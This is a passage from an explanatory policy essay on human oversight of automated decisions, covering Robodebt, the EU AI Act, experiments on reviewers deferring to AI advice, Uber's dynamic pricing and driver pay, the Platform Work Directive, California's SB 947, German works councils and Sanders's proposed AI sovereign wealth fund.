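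In February 2025 the court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It may help to tell her how the result would have changed with different data, such as a longer time at the same address. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's right.

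An explanation of this kind could have done more against Robodebt than a human reviewer did. If the department had written to Mia that it "assumed you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight", she and every journalist and lawyer she showed the letter to would have seen the mistake at once. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended something similar. It said departments should publish plain-language explanations on their websites and give independent experts access to the underlying rules.

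Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the decision.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than a right to complain afterwards by requiring human oversight of uses it classes as high-risk. A person must have the power and duty to check, change or stop what an AI system decides. High-risk uses include credit scoring and deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. EU rules on software that manages workers give them further protection.

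Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not specify how much time these people should have, or protect them if they often disagree with the machine.

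Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Supporters argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready, but the delay leaves people without these protections for at least 16 more months.

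Even then, a European Robodebt might escape the AI Act. The act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Dividing a yearly income by 26, as Robodebt did, is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers any automated processing of personal data. A crude rule can do as much damage as a sophisticated model, so legislators who want to prevent another Robodebt should not treat the AI Act as a replacement for Article 22.

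### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

These laws assume that a competent person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and found that the evidence largely contradicts this assumption. People struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and often override it in the wrong cases. Green also argues that oversight can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

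The EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals overseeing an AI would correct its discrimination. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. The professionals were about as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination. Because their own prejudices also influenced the outcome, replacing the AI with unaided humans would not have guaranteed fairness either.

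People can defer heavily to biased AI advice when job candidates look equally good. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose between candidates using AI recommendations that favoured some racial groups to varying degrees. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. With severely biased advice, they followed the AI's preference in up to 90 percent of cases. A manager who has to work with the new employee might take more care than these participants, who had no career at stake and little basis for choosing between similar applications. But real recruiters also see many similar applications, usually in a hurry.

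Expertise and training do not seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

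The design of a reviewer's job also affects how well they catch an AI's errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. Requiring some participants to enter a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An office should expect the same result if its staff can agree with the computer in one click but must fill in a long form to overrule it.

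The newest of these experiments also measured what people gain from AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave ran three studies in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. In the first study, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their results, but their accuracy still depended on whether the assistant was right.

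By those figures, an assistant that was right 80 percent of the time would raise overall accuracy by 17 points (0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 15), so relying on a good system can be sensible. But a legal right to human review exists for the other 20 percent of cases, where the assistant is wrong and people did worse with it than without it. The figures come from puzzles and would differ in a welfare office, but it still seems unwise to count a human reviewer as an independent safeguard if she sees the machine's answer before forming her own.

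### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who cannot reliably catch an automated system's mistakes may still take the blame for them. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. A person in this position has little control over the system but bears the legal and moral responsibility when it fails, which protects the company that built or runs it.

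A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the idea. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had assigned one person to a job that two used to share. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was clearly at fault for not watching the road, but Uber had given her the kind of monotonous task that people predictably fail at.

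Robodebt fits the idea only partly. The formal findings of misconduct were mainly against senior officials, because the Royal Commission could compel witnesses and documents. Frontline staff suffered because they had to answer calls from desperate people about debts they could not justify. One told the commission they had listened to suicide attempts over the phone and had later been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Without an inquiry, it would have been easy to blame mistaken debts on the officers who carried out the manual step.

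The AI Act could also create crumple zones, because a bank that has to name an overseer for its credit software gains someone to blame. The manager who approves an AI agent's order after ten seconds could be blamed in the same way. When the software makes an error, regulators should ask the bank for evidence that the overseer had a realistic chance of noticing it, and hold the bank responsible if she had no such chance.

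### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs enough time to have that chance. Someone who has to decide 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, too little time to read a year of payslips. Employers should set the workload by how long a case takes to decide without the machine, at least for a sample of cases. This will reduce the savings that made automation attractive.

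She also needs information that does not come from the machine. An officer with only the averaged figure could not have known that Mia was unemployed for half the year, but payslips or a phone call to the employer would have revealed it. It would also help if she recorded her own view before seeing the machine's answer, though this takes longer.

The authority to correct errors has to cover both the individual case and the rule behind it. A Robodebt officer who cancelled one debt would have left income averaging in place for everyone else. Reviewers need a way to report a suspected fault to someone who can suspend the whole system, and that person should have to reply in writing. The Royal Commission made similar recommendations for staff feedback and tribunal rulings. It wanted senior officials to see the rulings and the public to be able to read them.

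Finally, a reviewer must be able to disagree without suffering for it. Carney's account of losing his post would discourage others in similar jobs. The problem may have continued after the scheme ended. Neilson (2026) reports a staff member's allegation that she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (*Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). Routine management can also penalise reviewers, as when a daily target for closed cases counts against anyone who stops to investigate.

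An organisation can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions, for example by slipping 100 cases with known errors into a month's work and counting how many they catch. If they catch 30, reviewers miss 70 percent of such errors, and the organisation should not describe their review to regulators or customers as a safeguard. A low rate of overruling proves little by itself, because the machine may be accurate or the reviewers may not be paying attention.

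Even good reviewers depend on the honesty of the people who run the system, and Robodebt's officials hid the evidence that would have exposed it. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the public needs ways to challenge AI decisions collectively. They write mainly about private companies, but their three conditions fit Robodebt closely. People must be able to organise, power must be divided, and the public must have independent sources of information. Advocacy groups organised against Robodebt from the start but made no progress while officials controlled the information. The scheme ended after recipients, with lawyers' help, brought the question of whether it was lawful before a court that the department could not ignore.

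## Software that manages workers and the EU law on it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, set pay, or monitor, rate or dismiss workers. Most of Robodebt's victims received a few letters from its software, whereas a driver or courier who works through an app takes instructions from software all day, and the same software sets her pay and can end her work. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The practice began in food delivery and ride-hailing and has spread to cleaning, care work and translation.

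Ordinary employers also use software to manage workers. A legislative analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *SB 947* (2026), cites a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American workers reported some form of automated task management. The share was 63 percent among Black workers and 35 percent among white workers.

### How an app manages a driver

When a driver marks herself as available in a ride-hailing app, the platform starts tracking her location. When a passenger requests a ride, the software estimates the route, picks a driver and offers her the trip at a stated price. She has a short time to accept before the offer goes to someone else. After the trip, the passenger rates her, and the platform adds the rating to its record of the trips she has accepted, refused and cancelled. If her ratings fall too low or the software flags possible fraud, the platform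 may close her account, which the industry calls deactivation.

A platform can also learn from a driver's choices. If most drivers accept £8 for a certain trip, it has little reason to offer £10. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, argues that such pay systems continually test how little workers will accept. Uber's chief executive told investors in early 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. A driver cannot tell whether that means lower offers for drivers who rarely refuse or just more airport trips for drivers who like them.

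An Uber driver is free to refuse a trip but may worry about the consequences. One driver told researchers that after refusing two trips, he wondered whether the system was ignoring him and felt he had better accept the next offer even if it didn't suit him. This fear can benefit Uber even if the company doesn't punish refusals.

Mistakes can cost workers money. The Californian committee describes a driver whom Uber Eats suspended after its facial recognition software failed. The company had not told him how the process worked or given him an effective way to challenge it, and it later settled his claim. In another case, a data error led an employer's system to dismiss a software developer and lock him out of his office. He got his job back after three weeks without pay.

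### What Uber drivers found in their own data

A driver can see that her income has fallen but not whether other drivers have lost as much. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, addressed this problem using data protection law, which entitles people in Britain and the EU to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, 258 British drivers requested their records from Uber and shared them with the researchers, who were based at Oxford. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

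Uber's British fares used to depend on distance and time. The company kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber stopped showing drivers the fare and forbade them to ask passengers about it.

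The researchers found that average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell 14 percent, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. This counts all the time a driver is logged in and ready to work, which is how an employment tribunal defined working time in a ruling that the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. By that measure, pay fell 3 percent, from £37.01 to £35.91. The figures imply that drivers were driving to a passenger or carrying one for about 60 percent of their time online before the change and 53 percent after it, so most of the loss came from longer unpaid waits. Neither measure deducts fuel, insurance or repairs.

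Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, which would be true only if the researchers did not adjust these two figures for inflation.

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, but the median share rose to 29 percent. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The University of Oxford (2025) quotes Binns as saying that Uber takes a bigger cut of more valuable trips. Three invented trips show why this matters.

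| Passenger pays | Uber's share | Uber keeps | Driver receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 5% | £0.50 | £9.50 |
| £20 | 30% | £6.00 | £14.00 |
| £60 | 40% | £24.00 | £36.00 |
| £90 in total | 25% on average | £30.50 | £59.50 |

The three percentages average 25, the same as the old commission, but Uber keeps £30.50 of the £90 instead of the £22.50 it would have kept at a flat 25 percent. In the actual data, the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. This amount has to cover Uber's other costs as well as its profit. The paper does not mention adjusting these figures for inflation, which was high in those years, so the increase after inflation may be much smaller.

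Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). When the press had earlier reported that Uber took very high cuts, the company said that these disappeared when averaged over a week and that its share had been stable for years. The study's average supports this, but the table shows why a stable average percentage would not resolve the dispute.

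The sample is a more serious weakness. The 258 volunteers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, came through a group that campaigns against Uber's practices, so they may have had worse experiences than most. The study also cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period. The evidence on how Uber divides each fare is stronger, because the pricing software sets the split directly.

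Drivers' experience also lost some of its value. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict the next year's pay. A model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well, but one trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average. By 2024 the predictions were good again, so drivers can probably learn the new pattern, though Uber could change it.

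Under a fixed commission, a higher fare automatically meant higher pay for the driver. Uber removed that link by changing its software, without negotiating a new division of the fare. One driver told the researchers that drivers had all agreed to dynamic pricing because they had no other option. Control over pricing was therefore worth money to Uber. Drivers could refuse any single trip but had almost no influence over the rule that priced all of them.

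### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 for people who find work through apps and websites, but it does not cover British drivers. The directive first addresses workers' legal status. Platforms usually treat workers as self-employed, which leaves them without a minimum wage, sick pay or paid holidays. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law must now presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

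A separate chapter deals with algorithmic management, and most of it protects self-employed workers too. Article 7 bans platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or her private conversations, and from collecting data when she is not working or offering to work. Platforms may not use her data to predict whether she will join a union or to infer her health, ethnic origin or migration status. They may check her face against her own stored photograph, but may not search a database of faces to identify her.

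The ban on emotional data addresses a problem that already exists in the United States. Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente, which uses software to score her empathy. She has struggled with the software because her voice is hoarse (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The directive would not help her even if she worked in Europe, because a hospital's call centre is not a platform. But the EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces.

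Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers, by their first working day, which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. The platform must list the main factors behind those decisions and their relative importance, and tell workers before making changes that affect them. Worker representatives get a more detailed account. An Uber driver with these rights would learn what influences her pay, but the article does not clearly entitle her to know what the passenger paid, so she might still not know Uber's share.

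Under Article 11, a worker can demand an explanation of a significant automated decision and speak to a person about it. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

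Article 10 goes further for the most serious decisions, allowing only a human to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must have enough competent staff to oversee its systems and must let those staff overrule the software. It may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so, a protection that the AI Act does not give to human overseers. This protection should make honest reviews more likely, but the experiments on human review give little reason to expect that a person confirming the software's decisions will notice its mistakes.

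The directive therefore also requires checks for patterns across many decisions. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its systems affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must fix the system or stop using it. Platforms must also consult employees' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one. This matters because none of the 258 drivers could have made their joint finding alone. Self-employed workers, however, do not get the full right to consultation.

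### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the directive's requirements. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

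The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can take late countries to court, and they risk fines, but this will not quickly help a courier in Berlin. She generally cannot use a directive to bring a claim against a private company until Germany has passed a law implementing it. For now she has to rely on existing labour law and her data protection rights, including the right to contest fully automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

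In the autumn of 2026, Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, was still asking the government for a draft law. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the Bundesrat's suggestion that food delivery platforms should have to employ their riders directly. Many riders in Germany work for subcontractors, so the company that signs a rider's contract may have no control over the app that directs her.

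### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

In 2025, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", to regulate automated discipline and dismissal in all kinds of businesses. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that the bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Employers would also have had to tell employees and job applicants that they used AI for employment decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, and the law firm Ogletree quotes his objection to "overly broad restrictions".

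Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, tried again in February 2026 with Senate Bill 947. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) explains that the new bill dropped the advance notice and required employers to inform workers only after using such a system against them. The Senate approved the final version by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14, according to McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on 30 September. Johnson reports that unions had linked their support for any presidential campaign by Newsom to a package of nine AI bills, of which he signed seven.

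The enacted text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the output, and the employer may not use it if the human cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must give the employee a written notice that names someone to contact, and the employee can request a description of the data about her that the system used.

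Andon Labs already had people review Luna's recommendation to dismiss a shop employee. After July 2027 the company would probably also have to tell such an employee in writing that it had relied mainly on an automated system.

Legislators weakened the bill considerably over the summer. The version that the Assembly Committee analysed in June covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts, but the final law covers only employees. Most Californian app drivers are contractors, so the workers whose management is most automated get no protection from it. Legislators also removed the June version's restriction on using individual workers' data to set pay and its ban on using customer ratings as the main basis for employment decisions.

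The human check also became weaker. The June version of the bill required an independent investigation, but the final law lets the reviewer corroborate the system's output with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse worker's faulty scanner misses half the parcels she packs, the software will report that she is slow, and a manager who checks the scanner's records will agree. To discover the fault, he would need to visit her workstation or ask her about it, which the law does not require.

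The law also covers employers who claim that the software played only a minor part in their decision. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely mainly on that system or that it followed the rules. However, enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, because legislators removed workers' right to sue. The civil penalty is only 500 dollars per violation, though CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that the commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement.

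### German works councils

German employees can intervene through a works council before their employer starts using a system. Staff may elect a council to represent them in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

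If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can delay a system and bargain over its use, but it does not have an absolute veto. For example, it might accept software that plans delivery routes on condition that managers never use the data to rank individual drivers. Since 2021 the law has made it easier for a council to hire an expert on AI at the employer's expense.

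The right has gaps, because many small firms have no works council and councils do not represent the self-employed. A works council at a food delivery subcontractor would have to negotiate with an employer that may be unable to change the platform's app. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to let a council block employees' use of ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts.

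### Whether a say in technology changes anything

The evidence is mixed on whether worker representatives block new technology, as employers sometimes warn they will. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with works councils had somewhat less digital technology than similar ones without. The pattern reversed where many employees did physically demanding work, perhaps because machines could relieve them. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) studied more than 20,000 workplaces across Europe and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. Both studies report correlations, so some other difference between firms may explain both their use of technology and their having representatives.

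A 1994 change in German law provides better evidence about wages. Newly founded stock corporations no longer had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while older corporations had to keep them. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies founded just before and just after the change. The seats had no detectable effect on wages or the labour share and, if anything, increased investment.

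Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) found something similar in Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Productivity rose slightly, while wages, job security and other measures of job quality improved slightly or not at all.

These results suggest that giving workers a minority of board seats neither drives investment away nor gives them a much larger share of the proceeds. But such a minority is a weaker right than a German works council's power over monitoring software, and neither study tested that power or covered today's AI. Uber drivers who want a larger part of each fare would probably need to bargain over the pay formula and be able to withhold their work if bargaining failed.

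### Employers' objections

Business groups object first to the cost. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee that Senate Bill 947 would impose heavy compliance burdens, expose even the smallest employers to expensive lawsuits and discourage tools that could reduce bias. Legislators partly addressed these objections by removing workers' right to sue. Human review need not be ruinously expensive. A platform that closes 1,000 accounts a month and spends half an hour reviewing each would need 500 hours a month, or about three full-time employees. A driver who works 40 hours a week at the £19.06 an hour found in the Oxford study loses more than £760, before costs, for every week that a mistaken closure lasts.

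A better objection is that these rules can make decisions too slow. If a passenger reports an assault, the platform should suspend the driver within minutes, and the directive requires a human to make that decision at any hour. A large platform can keep staff on duty for this. It would have been more sensible to let small platforms suspend drivers automatically for a short time in emergencies, with a human decision within hours and pay for the lost time if the suspension was wrong. Negotiations with a German works council can take months, which is a disadvantage when software changes every few weeks. A general agreement on what the employer may do with the data would avoid a new negotiation over each update.

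Companies also say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help dishonest workers evade fraud checks. These are fair reasons to withhold source code or the exact threshold that triggers a fraud alert, but the directive requires companies to disclose the main factors and the reasons for a decision. Courts have been sceptical of broader claims. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that trade secrecy excused it from explaining why it had deactivated several drivers, and found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic.

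Secrecy about fares is especially hard to defend, since every passenger knows what she paid. Binns and colleagues point to a Colorado law that requires platforms to disclose fare information to drivers before they accept a ride. In the winter of 2024–25, Uber began showing its British drivers a weekly average of its share of fares, but it still does not show them its share of each trip.

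## Public shares in AI companies and who would control them

Uber's drivers had almost no influence over the software that divided each fare, and most people have even less bargaining power with an AI company. They could still share in its wealth by owning part of it. Equity, meaning ownership shares in a company, carries a claim on the company's value and usually a vote, so a public stake could bring in money, influence over the company, or both. In 2026 an American senator proposed giving such stakes to the state, while OpenAI and several British politicians proposed funds that would invest for citizens. A charity is already one of OpenAI's largest owners.

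### Half of every large AI company

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most ambitious plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. The bill would tax large AI companies half of their equity, payable only in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury. The company would lose no cash, but its existing shareholders' stake would be halved. Because the Treasury would receive half of every class of share, a founder could not keep control by handing over only shares with few votes.

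The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, robots that use AI, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That includes Nvidia and makers of industrial robots as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The full tax would apply once a company passed the threshold, so one with $201 million in AI sales would owe half its shares, while one with $199 million would owe nothing.

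The bill also taxes later share issues, though Sanders describes the tax as one-time. Whenever a company issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the public fund the same number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the first tax, and the fund owns half. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that is worth exactly what it cost. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. The earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion.

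The investors would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion, twice its cost. If the company borrowed the $10 billion instead, the data centre would only have to be worth what it cost. The bill would therefore encourage AI companies to borrow, which would make them more likely to fail in a downturn. Exempting shares sold to investors for cash would remove this incentive, but the fund's stake would then gradually fall below half.

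Companies that also run other businesses would have to split off the AI part within 90 days of the law's passage. The new AI company could not share a director or form a joint venture with a company outside the industry. This would be very hard for a company like Google, which uses its own models in its search engine, and 90 days is little time even to decide which parts of the company belong to the AI business.

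Sanders's bill, listed in U.S. Senate records as S. 4825, was referred to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. In August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed that it had one sponsor and had gone no further. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### What each American would receive

Sanders's summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion at June 2026 share prices. A 5 percent annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, before the fund's running costs. The estimate assumes that share prices would not fall when the state took half the votes.

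The table repeats the calculation for smaller stakes and for a market that has lost half its value. Anthropic's value is set at $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press's rough figure after the company's first day on the stock market in November 2026. OpenAI's is set at $852 billion, the valuation investors agreed to in March.

| Public stake | Value of the stake | Yearly payout at 5% | Per American | Per American if prices halve |
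|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all companies covered by the bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 | $515 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 | $51 |
| Half of Anthropic | $875 billion | $43.8 billion | $129 | $64 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $87.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $13 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 | $3 |

A 5 percent stake in a single company would give each American less than the price of a cinema ticket. A 50 percent stake in the industry would bring in about $86 a month, enough to help a poor family but not to replace anyone's wage.

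The plan would also move a great deal of wealth. The richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all equities, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. If AI shares follow the same pattern and all the owners are American, the other 90 percent of the population would lose about $490 billion of their shares, or $1,600 each, mostly through pensions and savings. They would gain a claim on $6.3 trillion of the fund, or about $20,600 each. But they could not sell this claim, and Congress would decide what they received from it.

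Sanders's summary adds that if AI shares fell, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the public would own half of the shares that lost value. If Congress relied on the fund to pay for health care, it would have to find the money elsewhere.

### Paying out when companies pay no dividends

The yearly payout is less certain than the summary implies. The bill authorises Congress to take 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, but Congress would still have to vote for the money and could spend it on schools or housing instead of payments to citizens.

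A bigger problem is that the fund would own shares but might have very little cash. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, the profits a company pays to its shareholders, but he acknowledged that many AI companies were not profitable (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*). Even the profitable ones would have to pay very large dividends. A company pays the same dividend on every share of the same class, so to give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion altogether. If they paid 1 percent of their value, which is more than most large technology companies pay, the fund would collect $70 billion, or about $206 per American.

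The commission that runs the fund could use its votes to demand larger dividends. The extra money would come out of spending on the data centres and research that are supposed to make the shares more valuable, and half of it would go to private shareholders.

Selling shares would raise cash without taking it from the companies. The bill seems to leave the commission free to sell, since it provides only that no payout shall "require" a sale, although Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell. If the fund sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake would shrink from 50 percent of each company to about 30 percent in ten years, and it would lose much of its voting power. Buyers would also have to spend $350 billion a year on the shares, which could depress the price.

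The government could instead borrow the money and keep the shares. At 4 percent interest, borrowing $350 billion costs $14 billion a year, and each further year of payments would add another $14 billion to the annual interest. This would make money if the shares gained value faster than the debt gathered interest, but otherwise taxpayers would be left with the debt. A fund that paid out only the dividends it received would be safer, but Sanders could not then promise anything close to $1,000.

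### Who would cast the votes

For Senator Bernie Sanders, control matters at least as much as money. He argues in his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that Americans must be able to slow AI down. A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's approval. One seat is for a representative of workers, and others are for people with experience of large funds, AI, privacy and public safety.

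The president would have to choose from seven lists, four written by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House. The two leaders would have to consult senior opposition members about five of the seats but could ignore their advice. If one party held the White House and both houses of Congress, as the Republicans did in June 2026, it would write every list, although the summary describes the names as bipartisan. No party could fill more than four of the seven seats, but four is still a majority. Because the five-year terms are not staggered, most of the seats would tend to become vacant together.

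The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may not hold, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar one for the head of the federal consumer finance agency. Sanders's opponents, rather than his allies, could therefore end up voting half the shares in OpenAI.

With half of the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority. It could not pass one if every other shareholder objected, but many small shareholders never vote, so it would usually win. A company that underpaid the tax would have to raise the fund's stake to 60 percent, which would give the commission full control.

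The commission would also have to elect as many of its own representatives to each board as it could. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it. This departs sharply from a director's normal duty of loyalty to the company.

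It also puts the fund's two purposes in conflict. Suppose an AI company could earn an extra $2 billion a year from a product that would put 100,000 call-centre workers out of work. The commission's representatives could block the product. If the company would have paid out all the extra profit, blocking the product would cost the fund $1 billion a year, or about $3 per American. Many citizens would probably accept that. But if the commission blocked every product that threatened jobs, the $1,000 payment would disappear, because investors value these companies so highly partly because they expect AI to do people's work.

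Another clause could stop the commission from slowing AI at all, because it bars the commission from using its votes at competing companies in a way that has "the effect of coordinating" how they compete. If the commission voted to delay a dangerous model at OpenAI and a similar one at Anthropic, either company could argue that this broke the rule. If it delayed only one, the other company would gain customers. A law that set the same safety test for every developer would avoid the problem, and it would also apply to foreign companies that sell in the United States.

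The bill gives the public ways to check on the commission. The commission would have to publish its votes every three months, and its members could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. The bill also requires a yearly report, but that requirement contains a drafting mistake. The report would have to describe what commissioners do on company boards, while another clause forbids commissioners to sit on those boards. It would not have to cover the representatives who do sit on them, whose decisions the public would want to know about.

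### OpenAI's citizens' fund and the 5 percent talks

OpenAI had suggested a milder form of public ownership two months earlier, in April. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), presented as a set of early ideas for discussion, includes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. The fund would invest in AI companies and in the many other firms that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left it to governments and companies to work out together where the fund's first money would come from.

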